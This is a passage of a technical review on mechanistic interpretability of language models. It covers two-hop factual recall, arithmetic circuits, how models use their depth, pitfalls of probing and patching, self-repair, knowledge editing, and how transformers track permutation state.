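Two-step, or "two-hop", factual questions allow a test on more varied material. To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model has to recall that John Lennon performed the song and that Yoko Ono was his wife. Lennon is the bridge entity, the intermediate result that links the two facts. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) built 82,020 such questions from the Wikidata database. For each model, they dropped the questions it could answer from an incomplete prompt, such as "The spouse of Imagine is", because it might not need the bridge entity for those.

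They read the activations with Patchscopes, a method that copies a vector into a separate prompt in which the model describes an unnamed item. If the model then describes John Lennon, the vector represents him in a form the model can use. For questions the models answered correctly, the table gives the average layer at which each entity first became readable.

| Model | Number of layers | Bridge entity at "Imagine" | Bridge entity at "is" | Answer at "is" |
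|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 15.3 | 16.2 |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 18.2 | 16.9 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 14.3 | 13.5 |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 35.2 | 30.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 11.4 | 14.1 |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 12.2 | 13.5 |

In all six models, Lennon becomes readable at "Imagine" before Ono becomes readable at "is". Biran and colleagues tested whether relevant information moves to the final token by blocking attention between the two positions, seven layers at a time, and by looking for the bridge entity at "is". At least one test detected this movement in 78 to 97 per cent of correctly answered questions, mostly in the middle layers. The two steps therefore differ in position as well as depth.

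The fourth column is harder to fit into a strict sequence. In three of the models, the bridge entity becomes readable at "is" later, on average, than the answer. The averages cover different sets of questions, so this order need not occur in any single question. But it would make sense if the vector at "Imagine" already contained some facts about Lennon, including his wife, and attention fetched the relevant one directly. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) calls the assumption that hops follow the order of the layers the "hop-aligned circuit hypothesis", and asks what other mechanism could explain the answers if that assumption is wrong.

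### Running out of layers

Models often fail these questions even though they know both facts. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) notes that earlier research found many cases in which a model retrieves the right bridge entity but its higher layers don't use it. Similarly, Biran and colleagues could still read the bridge entity at "Imagine" in 41 to 78 per cent of the questions that a model got wrong despite knowing both facts.

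The proposed explanation is that the first step finishes too late. The weights that link Lennon to his wife may lie in layers below the one that identifies him, where the model can no longer use them. Even if higher layers also store the fact, too few layers may remain to retrieve it and turn it into an output.

To test this, Biran and colleagues took the vector at one position from a later layer, ran the same prompt again, and inserted the vector at the same position in an earlier layer. This "back-patching" lets the model process its later result with the weights of earlier layers, without adding information from outside the original run. For 32 to 66 per cent of the failed questions, depending on the model and position, back-patching between at least one pair of layers produced the right answer.

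This is good evidence that many failed runs contained what the model needed but had too few layers left to use it. However, a question counts as repaired in these percentages if any pair of layers works. A 32-layer model has 496 possible pairs, and choosing the right one requires knowing the answer, so the figures are closer to an upper limit than to a realistic gain. Back-patching also can't distinguish between having too few layers and lacking the right facts in the higher ones. The timing of the first step isn't a complete explanation either, since the bridge entity appeared later on average in failed questions than in successful ones in only four of the six models.

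*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports a related problem with invented facts that models learned in fine-tuning. Models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o failed to combine two of these facts but could succeed when one of the facts was real. One possible reason is that fine-tuning doesn't store the second fact in layers late enough for the model to use it after recalling the first, though the result alone doesn't show this.

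### From Dallas to Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) trained a replacement for the feed-forward blocks of Claude 3.5 Haiku, with 30 million features that are easier to interpret than neurons. They then used attribution graphs to trace how these features influenced one another on the two-step prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin".

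In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. Separately, features for the word "capital" activate a group of features that promote the names of capitals in general. Both branches lead to features that promote "Austin". Recalling Texas and preparing to name a capital don't depend on each other, so they can happen in the same layers. Even in this simple example, depth orders only some of the steps.

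The graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it by intervening in the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features, left the general "capital" group almost unchanged, and made the model name the capitals of other states. Suppressing the features for "capital" weakened the general "capital" group but had little effect on the Texas features. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". Some of the effects on other features follow from the way the method fixes activations, so the changes in the model's answers are better evidence.

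Besides the two-step route, the graph contains a shortcut from Dallas to Austin, which could come from texts that mention both cities. The researchers also chose this example from their successes, and their method gave them a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### How many steps models manage

Shortcuts can make models look better at combining facts than they are. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model may have seen her name and "United States" together often enough to guess the answer. Yang and colleagues therefore excluded questions whose first entity and answer might have appeared together in training.

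Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, wrote a new set of questions that models have to answer immediately. One question is which element has an atomic number equal to Nikola Tesla's age at death. Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered 60 per cent of the two-step questions and 34 per cent of the three-step questions correctly. Claude Opus 4 answered 31 and 7 per cent correctly, better than the newer Opus 4.5. These drops are about what one would expect if each additional step had the same chance of success, since 0.60 × 0.60 is 0.36 and 0.31 × 0.31 is 0.10.

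Models do even worse on longer chains. *ImplicitHop* (2026) tested DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models, with written reasoning switched off, on questions about facts that each model knew. They correctly answered 37 to 64 per cent of two-step questions, but at most 12 per cent of those with four or more steps. With a 64 per cent success rate for each additional step, they would have answered 26 per cent of four-step questions correctly. The sharper fall is consistent with a limit on depth, although later steps could also be harder for other reasons.

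The models were far better at combining facts given in the prompt, with accuracy of at least 94 per cent for up to three steps. This fits the explanation from back-patching, because attention can retrieve a fact from the prompt at any layer with a suitable head, while a fact stored in the weights is available only at certain layers. At six steps, Kimi's accuracy on facts from the prompt was 29 per cent, and the other two models were at chance. When the prompt gave the facts under their real names, so that the models could also use facts stored in their weights, accuracy at six steps rose to between 36 and 71 per cent.

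A model can have enough layers for a two-step computation and still fail to do it. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports on models with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens. The prompt gave three people's birth years and said that each of three others was born in the same year as one of them. When asked for the birth year of one of these others, no model reliably beat the 33.3 per cent expected from guessing. Changes to the wording and the architecture didn't help. Every fact was in the prompt, so where the weights store facts can't explain the failure. The models probably hadn't learned to chain the two lookups.

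### Mental arithmetic at the last token

Two-step recall uses both depth and position, because the model identifies Lennon at one token and his wife at another. In simple arithmetic, position seems to matter much less. In *All for One*, Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) studied how Llama 3 8B completes sums such as A + B + C, where each number is one token. They tested whether the model needs to add the first two numbers at the position of the second and store the result there until it adds the third.

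Their method restricts the network in three stages. For the first 15 of its 32 layers, no token may receive information about the particular numbers elsewhere in the prompt. To enforce this, they replaced each token's vector with its average over prompts that have the same token in that place and random numbers in the others:

$$\tilde h_{15,t} = \mathbb{E}\big[h_{15,t}(x') \mid x'_t = x_t\big].$$

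The vector at "17" can then still represent 17 as part of a sum, but it contains no information about the other numbers in the sum. In the next two layers, only the last token may read from the others. In the remaining 15 layers, the last token may read only from itself and from the first token, which the model needs as an attention sink.

This restricted network preserved 99.5 per cent of the answers that the full model got right. Performance collapsed if the first stage lasted one layer longer. The two transfer layers also matter in the unrestricted model. Blocking the last token from attending to the others in just the first of these layers caused a large drop in performance on every task. Mamidanna and colleagues could remove 59 of the 64 attention heads in the two layers and still get 95.5 per cent accuracy. Three of the important heads each attend to a different one of the three numbers.

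The experiment is strong evidence that Llama 3 8B doesn't need to store a partial sum at an earlier position, but the full model may sometimes do so anyway. The result is also narrow. The same restrictions preserved all the correct answers to "The sum of A and B is", but at most 2 per cent when the numbers appeared in a short story about cookies or a line of Python code. Two older models, Pythia and GPT-J, needed seven or eight transfer layers and kept only about 60 to 65 per cent of their correct answers on additions.

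Locating the work at one position doesn't show that it happens in steps. All three numbers reach the last token at almost the same depth, and the model could add them without first computing A + B. Mamidanna and colleagues take their findings as evidence against the successive hops between layers that researchers have found in factual recall. Working in steps is more plausible for the sum in Opus 4.5, because it involves multiplying the result of an addition.

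### Whether later layers build on earlier ones

If layers are steps, harder problems should use more of them. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, tested this mainly on Llama 3.1 70B. They skipped one layer at a time and measured how much this changed what each later layer adds to the residual stream. If $c_\ell = h_{\ell+1} - h_\ell$ is the normal contribution of layer $\ell$ and $\bar c_\ell$ its contribution after the skip, the measure is

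$$\frac{\|c_\ell - \bar c_\ell\|}{\|c_\ell\|}.$$

Skipping a layer in the first half of the network considerably changed what later layers contributed. Skipping one in the second half changed this much less, although it affected the next-token prediction about as much. The second half had almost no effect on later tokens, except near the very top. From around the middle, the logit lens output increasingly matched the final output. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the second half mostly refines the prediction for the current token and doesn't compute results for later layers to build on.

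They then looked for signs that harder problems use later layers. Their depth score averages the layer numbers, weighted by the importance $e_\ell$ of each layer:

$$d = \frac{\sum_\ell \ell\, e_\ell}{\sum_\ell e_\ell}.$$

The score is 20 if only layers 10 and 30 matter, and matter equally. In tests with 20 examples per level, the score didn't rise with the number of hops in factual questions or with the difficulty of mathematics problems. In a separate arithmetic example on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, erasing the information at each token, layer by layer, showed that all the numbers remained important until about the middle of the network, including those that a stepwise calculation would need last.

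These findings don't rule out an ordered calculation at the last token. The erasure test shows how long the network keeps reading a number from its original position. If attention copies all the numbers to the last token at about the same depth, as in *All for One*, their original positions will all stop mattering at about that depth, even if the model then combines the numbers one by one. The depth score measures effects on later tokens, so it can also miss a result that the model computes and uses at a single position, such as 21 in Opus 4.5. The skipping test does include effects on the current token, but it used ten problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with written-out solutions. Writing out the steps leaves less for the model to work out silently.

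The comparison between models of different sizes avoids these problems. Csordás and colleagues trained linear maps to predict the activations of Qwen 2.5 14B from those of the much smaller Qwen 2.5 1.5B. Layers at the same relative depth matched best. If the larger model used its extra layers for additional steps, some of those layers should have had no good match in the smaller model. Instead, the larger model seems to do similar processing in smaller increments. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) extended the analysis to Qwen models with up to 32 billion parameters, including versions trained to reason, and again found that they underused their depth.

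Training seems to be part of the reason. When Csordás and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on mathematics problems, later steps of a calculation did use later layers. The effect was stronger in MoEUT, a design that applies the same layers repeatedly and so makes knowledge from early layers available later on. It was stronger still when the models were trained to predict only the answers. On calculations longer than those in training, predicting only the answers raised accuracy from 36 to 63 per cent for MoEUT and from 41 to 48 per cent for the standard transformer. Fine-tuning an existing Llama model mostly failed to produce the same use of depth. A transformer can therefore learn to use its layers as steps, but ordinary training on text may do little to encourage this.

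### Parallel routes within one step

Even a single addition can involve several processes at once. Gurnee and colleagues examined a feature that activates when the sum of two numbers ends in 95. Its input weights respond to two groups of numbers, those that end in 5 and those whose last two digits are close to 95. Each group includes many wrong answers, but only numbers ending in 95 belong to both. The feature then raises the scores of numbers ending in 95 and lowers the scores of their neighbours.

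This feature combines an exact last digit with a rough estimate of the last two digits. Neither depends on the other, so the network can compute them in the same layers or in either order. A lens that shows only the sum would make the addition look like one step at one depth. Patching the sum would confirm where the model uses it but would not reveal the two separate computations that produced it.

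## Whether a value that can be decoded at a site is used there

Each of the three views depends on experiments that find a value at a site. These experiments can mislead because a probe may read a value that the network never uses, or a patch may make the network respond to an activation in a way it normally doesn't. Arithmetic allows a clean test because researchers can use the formula for the answer to list the possible intermediate results in advance.

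### A quotient that the output does not read

Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, trained small transformers to find one digit of a number written in another base. The prompt gives a number $N$, a base $B$ and a digit position $D$, counted from zero at the right-hand end. The answer is

$$y = \left\lfloor \frac{N}{B^D} \right\rfloor \bmod B.$$

For digit 1 of 255 in base 16, dividing 255 by 16 gives 15.94, which rounds down to 15. The remainder after dividing 15 by 16 is 15, so the answer is 15. A network that followed the formula would compute the power $B^D$, then the quotient $N/B^D$, then the digit. Three 10-layer networks trained from different starting weights averaged 99.83 per cent accuracy on combinations of numbers and bases that were not in the training data.

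Linear probes decoded the intermediate results roughly where a step-by-step calculation would produce them. The test prompts end with the digit position, followed by a marker where the network starts its answer. At the digit-position token, probes predicted $B^D$ with an $R^2$ (the share of variance predicted) of 1.00 in layer 0 and the quotient with an $R^2$ of 0.96 in layer 2. The probes decoded the answer best at the output positions in the last layer. This suggests the network computes the quotient at the digit-position token and passes it to the output.

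A linear formula applied directly to $N$, $B$ and $D$ predicted the quotient with an $R^2$ of only 0.50, so the network does make the quotient easier to decode. However, probes also worked well on networks with random weights. For the quotient, training closed at most 33 per cent of the gap between the untrained score and a perfect one, compared with 98 per cent for $B^D$ in layer 0. Probes probably work on untrained networks because attention already brings the digits of $N$ and $B$ to later tokens, where random nonlinear layers combine them in hundreds of ways. A linear probe can approximate many functions from these combinations.

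Darade and Thorat then tested what the output positions read from the digit-position token. Blocking this attention in every layer reduced accuracy to 32 per cent, so the network does use this route. Blocking it only in layers 4 to 9 had almost no effect, while blocking it in layers 1 to 9 reduced accuracy to 35 per cent. The network therefore relies mainly on what the token contains in the early layers. This could include the quotient, which probes can also read there.

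In the decisive experiment, the output positions read this token's keys and values from a donor prompt instead of the original prompt, in every layer. Everything else came from the original. Each donor differed from the original in only one respect and had a different answer.

| What differs in the donor prompt | Original answer | Donor's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Number $N$ | 100% | 0% |
| Base $B$ | 100% | 0% |
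| Digit position $D$ | 0% | 99.84% |

Suppose the original prompt asks for digit 1 of 255 in base 16 and the donor has 100 in place of 255. The donor's quotient is 6.25 and its answer is 6. If the output positions used the quotient from the digit-position token, the patch should change the answer from 15 to 6. The patch never changed the networks' answers in this way. The networks used the requested digit position from this token and nothing that depended on the number or the base.

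This shows that a value can be represented without being used, since probes can read the quotient from the digit-position token but it has no effect on the answer there. The causal mask strengthens the result because only the output positions come after that token in the test prompts, so no other position could have read the quotient from it. Darade and Thorat suggest that the quotient could be a by-product of shared weights, because processing that is useful at the output positions also runs at positions where its result is not used.

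They also searched for a small set of attention links that could do the task. About 20 per cent of the candidate links were enough for 93.4 per cent accuracy, and these carried $N$, $B$ and $D$ to the output positions by mostly separate routes. The researchers did not work out how the output positions combine the three inputs, so these positions might still compute the quotient themselves. The finding therefore concerns where the network uses a quotient, and does not establish whether the network divides at all.

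A 5-layer version gave the same pattern, but all these networks learned a single task with sequences of at most 13 tokens. The study disproves the general rule that a network uses whatever a probe can read, but it doesn't show how often the rule fails in language models. In a language model, a value that isn't needed for the next answer may still help with later text, which was impossible in this study because the prompts ended with the answer.

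### Values that a large model uses for some tasks only

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports a related result for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which read a Spanish passage that never named its language. Some tasks required the model to name the language or answer a question that depended on it, such as naming a famous author who wrote in that language. Others required it to continue the passage or say whether the passage switched languages partway through. "Spanish" appeared in the J-lens about equally often in all these tasks.

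Swapping the J-lens vectors for "Spanish" and "French" at the question's tokens made the model identify the language as French and name Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected a French sentence inserted into the text. Results for eight passages followed this pattern. The direction for "Spanish" therefore affects some tasks and is present but unused in others.

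The model must still use some information about the language to write Spanish. The swap covered only the question, so attention could retrieve that information from the passage. The experiment shows that continuing the text doesn't depend on the language name in J-space at the question, but it doesn't show where the model gets the information.

A second experiment used passages with lines of roughly equal length. The researchers swapped numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties at every position. When asked for the length of a line, the model changed its answer from 46 to 65, but when it continued the passage, it broke the line in the same place as before. Number words were almost absent from the J-lens while the model continued the text, so the swap had almost nothing to change. The model must have tracked the line length in another form, so this is not another case of a value that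 is present but unused.

Decoding a value with a lens is weak evidence that the model uses it. A lens can also miss a value that the model uses, so a failed readout is weak evidence that the information is absent. Gurnee and colleagues asked a model for the next word of a passage whose grammar required an adjective. The model gave one, but "adjective" did not appear in the lens. When they asked for the part of speech instead, "adjective" appeared at three positions.

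### Patches that open a dormant pathway

Patching directly tests whether a value is used, but patching one direction can create an effect that the network doesn't normally produce. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) demonstrates this with a network that copies its input $x$. Its hidden layer is $(x, 0, x)$, and its output is $0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3$. The third coordinate carries $x$ to the output. The first varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. The second could affect the output but is dormant, because it is always 0.

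Patching along a direction $v$ of length one replaces only that component of the activation $h$ with its value in another run, $h'$:

$$h_{\text{patched}} = h + (v^\top h' - v^\top h)\,v.$$

If $x = 1$ in the first run and $x = 5$ in the second, patching from the second into the first along $v = (1,1,0)/\sqrt{2}$ turns $(1,0,1)$ into $(3,2,1)$, and the output becomes $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$. The patch appears to have transferred the input, although the third coordinate, which carries it, is still 1. The output changed because the two runs differ in the disconnected first coordinate, and patching that difference along $v$ activated the dormant second coordinate.

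Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small on the task of completing "John gave a drink to" with the right name. They used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that patching it changes the output as intended. They applied it to the feed-forward block in layer 8, which lies between the inhibition heads and the mover heads but contributes little to this task. In the table, 100 per cent means that, on average, the model no longer prefers the right name.

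| What they patched in the feed-forward block | Loss of preference for the right name |
|---|---|
| All hidden activations | −8% |
| The trained direction | 46.7% |
| The trained direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% |

A block like this has 3,072 hidden activations but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so its activation space has at least 2,304 disconnected dimensions, which have no effect on its output. Makelov and colleagues therefore expect such misleading directions to be common in feed-forward blocks that lie between two communicating components.

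Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that removing the disconnected part is a bad test, because in the example network it rejects even the third coordinate, which carries the signal. The direction $(0,0,1)$ splits into a disconnected part $(0,-0.4,0.8)$ and a remainder $(0,0.4,0.2)$. Patching along the remainder alone changes the output from 1 to only 1.8, instead of to 5. They also note that patching the trained direction in GPT-2 changed only 4.2 per cent of the answers, which they regard as a failure to find any structure. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components share this signal, so a component can matter without changing the answer by itself.

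The calculation is correct, so the fall from 46.7 to 13.5 per cent doesn't prove that the direction is misleading. But the calculation doesn't affect the comparison with the whole block. Replacing all the block's activations slightly strengthened the preference for the right name, so the block as a whole doesn't carry the signal that the trained direction seemed to reveal.

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, turn this comparison into a general check. They prove that, for small changes, the effects of patching orthogonal parts of an activation add up to the effect of patching all of it. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest changes the output in the opposite direction. The example network is linear, so the sum is exact. Patching along $(1,1,0)/\sqrt{2}$ changes the output by +4, along $(1,-1,0)/\sqrt{2}$ by −4, and along $(0,0,1)$ by +4.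 Patching the whole activation changes it by the sum of these effects, +4.

Distributed alignment search often finds directions with a larger effect than replacing the whole state, because its usual training objective rewards ever larger effects. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, intervening on a trained direction just before the output changed the answer three times as much as replacing the whole state. When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained directions to match the effect of the whole state instead, most of the excess disappeared. Directions trained with the usual objective also had effects at sites inside the network where replacing the whole state had no significant effect.

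An excess alone doesn't mean the site is wrong. In GPT-2, a direction trained in the residual stream after layer 8 scored 140.7 per cent, compared with 123.6 per cent for the whole stream. The whole stream clearly carries the signal, and only the size of the direction's effect is in doubt.

### Later components that compensate

Conversely, ablation can make an important site look unimportant. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, replaced the output of single layers in a 7-billion-parameter model as it recalled facts. After they replaced an attention layer's output, a later attention layer often contributed more to the original answer, and later feed-forward blocks suppressed that answer less. In the middle layers, where the effect was strongest, these changes restored about 70 per cent of the lost score, so the drop in the final score reflected less than a third of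 the layer's direct contribution.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same effect for individual attention heads in ordinary text. If a head adds 0.5 to the right token's score and removing it lowers that score by only 0.2, later parts of the network have made up the other 0.3. The amount of repair varied greatly from token to token and sometimes exceeded the head's original contribution. Possibly 30 per cent of the repair came from normalisation, which rescales the residual stream vector to a standard length. Removing a head's output usually shortens that vector, so the rescaling amplifies everything that remains.

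This looks as if backup components take over when another component fails. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the components involved act the same way all the time. They studied four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters that had to judge statements true or false. In each, one or two neurons carried more than half of the preference for the right verdict. The researchers varied the signal from these neurons with a dose $\lambda$, which is 1 in a normal run, 0 when the signal doesn't distinguish true from false, and −1 when it has the value for the opposite verdict. They describe the contribution of a later component $r$ to the right verdict as

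$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda.$$

Suppose $\text{own}_r$ is 1 and $\gamma_r$ is −3. The component contributes −2 in a normal run, which opposes the verdict, and +1 when $\lambda$ is 0, which supports it, although its rule is the same in both cases. Of 81 directions in later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the response at doses in between with a median error of 9 per cent of each direction's range.

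That is good evidence against a switch for this task. But the straight line holds only within the signal's normal range, and the researchers chose the directions for their links to words about truth and falsehood. They attribute at most 4.5 per cent of the compensation they checked to normalisation, so its role may differ between tasks. Whichever explanation is right, a small drop after ablation doesn't prove that the model had a spare copy, because weaker opposition from later components would give the same result.

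### Finding a fact and editing it

Researchers have also tried to confirm a location by changing the weights there, as Meng, Bau and colleagues did for facts in GPT-2 XL. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether such edits work better in the layers where a fact appears to be stored. For 652 facts that GPT-J knew, they compared how strongly each layer's activations restored the fact with how well an edit in that layer worked.

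At layer 6, where this model is usually edited, the correlation between localisation results and editing success was −0.13. Across layers, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variance in editing success, and adding the localisation results raised this only to 94.8 per cent. This may be partly because edits succeeded almost everywhere, with average scores above 96 per cent in all tested layers but the last, which left little variation to explain. That can't be the whole reason, because with other editing methods and goals the layer explained 58.5 per cent on average, and localisation still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

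Hase and colleagues say that localisation and editing answer different questions, not that the localisation is wrong. Restoring activations shows where information about a fact is during a forward pass, while editing shows where a change can override that information. Makelov and colleagues offer a mechanism for this difference. The edits add a rank-one matrix, which has approximately the same effect as patching a single direction and can activate a dormant pathway whether or not the block stores the fact.

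The problem extends beyond facts. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, studied an experiment in which changing 16 of a model's 1,024 attention heads, selected using probes, made its answers more truthful. The standard edit worked much better at these heads than at random ones, but when the researchers optimised the edit for each set of heads, random sets often did just as well. They also tested 24 random heads individually and found five where an edit was as effective as fine-tuning output weights across the whole model, so a successful edit at one head doesn't show that the behaviour is located only there.

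Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, reply that localisation can help if it identifies the right mechanism. They confirm that methods based only on a component's effect on the output often do no better than training the entire model. They looked instead for the feed-forward blocks that add a fact, such as an athlete's sport, to the subject's vector before later components extract it. In three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, edits limited to these blocks held up better when tested with multiple-choice questions, and when the researchers retrained the models on half of the old facts and checked whether the other half returned.

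An edit that succeeds on the original prompt is weak evidence of where information is stored, because edits at many different places can override the output. Success across differently worded questions is stronger evidence, because it requires changing information that those questions share.

### Tests for a claim about location

Suppose someone claims that a model holds "spider" at the token "webs" and uses it there to find the number of legs. The claim should pass these tests:

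- Probes should read the animal at "webs" much better than they do in the same network with random weights. Without this baseline, an $R^2$ of 0.96 can come largely from the architecture and the data.
- The value should be necessary, so removing the animal at "webs" should disrupt the answer but not unrelated abilities. Because later components can compensate, researchers should also measure the immediate effect on the components that are supposed to read it.
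- The value should be sufficient, so inserting "ant" at "webs" should make the model answer 6. Researchers should compare any trained direction with a patch of the whole vector from a run about ants. If only the trained direction works, the effect may come from the training.
- The effect should be specific to the route. Replacing only what "is" reads from "webs" should change the answer when the donor prompt describes another animal, and not when it differs only in ways that shouldn't matter.

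In the base-digit networks, the requested digit position passes the causal tests at its own token. Blocking the route disrupts the answer, substituting a donor's digit position produces the donor's answer, and changing the number or the base has no effect. The quotient at the same token fails these tests, despite its high probe score. Swapping "spider" for "ant" can't settle the claim about "webs", because the swap was made at every position.

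## Whether transformers keep a running state or rebuild it

Text often describes something that changes as it goes on, such as the score in a match or the position of a ball under one of three cups. A recurrent network follows such changes with a running state $s_t$, which it computes from the previous state and the new token $x_t$:

$$s_t = f(s_{t-1}, x_t).$$

A transformer can't follow this rule for long, because a state has to move up a layer to reach the next position. Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026), in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, point out that the state therefore climbs through the network with every update until it runs out of layers. Alternatively, each position can work out its state from the whole context,

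$$s_t = g(s_0, x_1, \dots, x_t),$$

without using the finished state of the position before it. Both rules give the same answers, so only experiments on the activations can tell them apart.

### Permutation tracking

Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, studied the question with permutation tracking. The model reads a sequence of shuffles and has to give the order of a few objects after each one. For example, F might swap the first two of three cups and L the last two. Starting from ABC, F gives BAC, and L then gives BCA. Doing L before F gives CAB, so counting the shuffles of each kind isn't enough to find the order.

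With five or more objects, many other tracking problems reduce to this one, including evaluating Boolean expressions and simulating machines with a fixed number of states. Li and colleagues therefore use it as a model for state tracking in general.

Shuffles are associative, so a network can merge neighbouring shuffles into one before it knows the order of the cups. For example, F followed by L always moves the first cup to the end, whichever cup that is. Each shuffle also has a parity, odd or even, depending on the number of swaps it takes. F and L are odd, and F followed by L is even. The parity of a long sequence depends only on how many odd shuffles it contains, which makes it easier to compute than the order of the cups.

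### Four algorithms and the patterns they predict

Li and colleagues describe four algorithms that a transformer might use:

- The sequential algorithm updates the state from left to right. Each position takes the state from the one before, one layer further up.
- The parallel algorithm works out the state at every position in a fixed number of layers, however long the sequence is. A method of this kind exists for three objects.
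- The associative algorithm merges neighbouring shuffles into blocks and doubles the length of the blocks in each layer.
- The parity-associative algorithm computes the parity in a few early layers and obtains the rest of the answer by merging blocks.

To tell these apart, the researchers used pairs of sequences that differ only in the first shuffle. They ran the model on the altered sequence and, in one layer, replaced the activations from the first position up to a chosen one with those from the original run. This restores the original answer only if the information the model needs about the first shuffle has not yet moved past the chosen position. The number of positions they have to replace shows how far the information has moved by that layer. They also trained linear probes to read the state and its parity in every layer.

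| Algorithm | Positions that must be restored | What probes can read |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential | One more in each layer | The share of readable states grows steadily with depth |
| Parallel | Only the first, up to a fixed layer; after that, restoring earlier positions has no effect | All states, after a fixed number of layers |
| Associative | Twice as many in each layer | The share of readable states doubles in each layer |
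| Parity-associative | Twice as many in each layer, but after the early layers this no longer restores the parity | Parity early on; the share of readable states doubles in each layer |

### The associative scan on eight shuffles

The procedure for merging blocks is called an associative scan. Let $a_t$ be the shuffle at position $t$, counted from zero, and $h_{t,\ell}$ the product that this position holds after layer $\ell$. In each layer, a position fetches the block that ends just before its own block begins and joins the two:

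$$h_{t,\ell} = h_{t-2^{\ell-1},\,\ell-1}\; h_{t,\,\ell-1} = a_{t-2^{\ell}+1}\cdots a_t .$$

After layer $\ell$, a position therefore holds the product of the last $2^\ell$ shuffles, or of all the shuffles so far if there are fewer. The table shows which shuffles each position has combined.

| | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 3 | 0 | 0–1 | 0–2 | 0–3 | 0–4 | 0–5 | 0–6 | 0–7 |
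| Layer 2 | 0 | 0–1 | 0–2 | 0–3 | 1–4 | 2–5 | 3–6 | 4–7 |
| Layer 1 | 0 | 0–1 | 1–2 | 2–3 | 3–4 | 4–5 | 5–6 | 6–7 |
| Input | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |

Suppose the eight shuffles are F, L, F, L, F, L, F, L. In layer 1, position 7 merges the last two shuffles into "move the first cup to the end". In layer 2, it fetches the same instruction from position 5 and combines the two into "move the last cup to the front". In layer 3, it fetches "move the last cup to the front" from position 3 and combines it with its own copy, which gives "move the first cup to the end", so ABC becomes BCA. This takes three layers, while merging the shuffles from left to right takes seven steps, one after another.

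Position 7 never reads the finished state at position 6. Until layer 3, it holds only an instruction for turning one order of the cups into another, not the order itself. The advantage over left-to-right updating grows with the length of the sequence. Combining 100 shuffles takes seven layers, because seven layers can cover up to $2^7 = 128$ shuffles, while updating from left to right takes 99 steps.

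### What trained models learned

Li and colleagues generated a million sequences of 100 shuffles, for three objects and for five, and trained GPT-2 and Pythia models of various sizes on them. Most of the detailed analysis used Pythia-160M. Some models matched the predictions for the associative algorithm and others matched those for the parity-associative one. Training runs that differed only in the order of the data could produce either kind. The researchers found no evidence of the sequential algorithm or the fully parallel one, although a parallel method exists for three objects.

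Other measurements support this division. In parity-associative models, some heads in early layers attend almost exclusively to odd shuffles. The clearest of these heads favoured odd shuffles at 90 per cent of the sequence lengths tested, compared with at most 6 per cent for any head in the associative models. In associative models, the strongest attention links form a tree in which higher layers reach further back. Erasing the activations at single positions showed, as expected, that every position mattered in early layers and that the important positions were spaced more and more widely in higher layers. If the state passed from each position to the next, erasing the position that held it would stop it from reaching later positions.

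Which algorithm a model learned depended more on its type and starting weights than on its size. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the associative and parity-associative algorithms. Pythia models mostly learned the associative algorithm if they had been pretrained on text, and the parity-associative one if they started from random weights. Training a model on parity first pushed it towards the parity-associative algorithm.

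Training had to favour something other than the sequential algorithm, because Pythia-160M has 12 layers and one update per layer can't get through 100 shuffles. The experiment therefore shows what models do when they have too few layers to keep a running state, but not what they do when there are only three or four updates. Li and colleagues also say that a model implementing an algorithm must show the predicted patterns, but that the patterns don't prove the model implements it exactly.

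Neither algorithm extends well to longer inputs. Models gave perfect answers up to about the length they had trained on, and accuracy then fell steeply. Associative models generally stayed accurate on longer inputs than the others did. In parity-associative models, the parity was still correct at lengths where the order of the objects was already wrong. In a separate test that lengthened the training sequences in stages, all five models mastered 25 shuffles, but only those that learned the associative algorithm could already handle 50.

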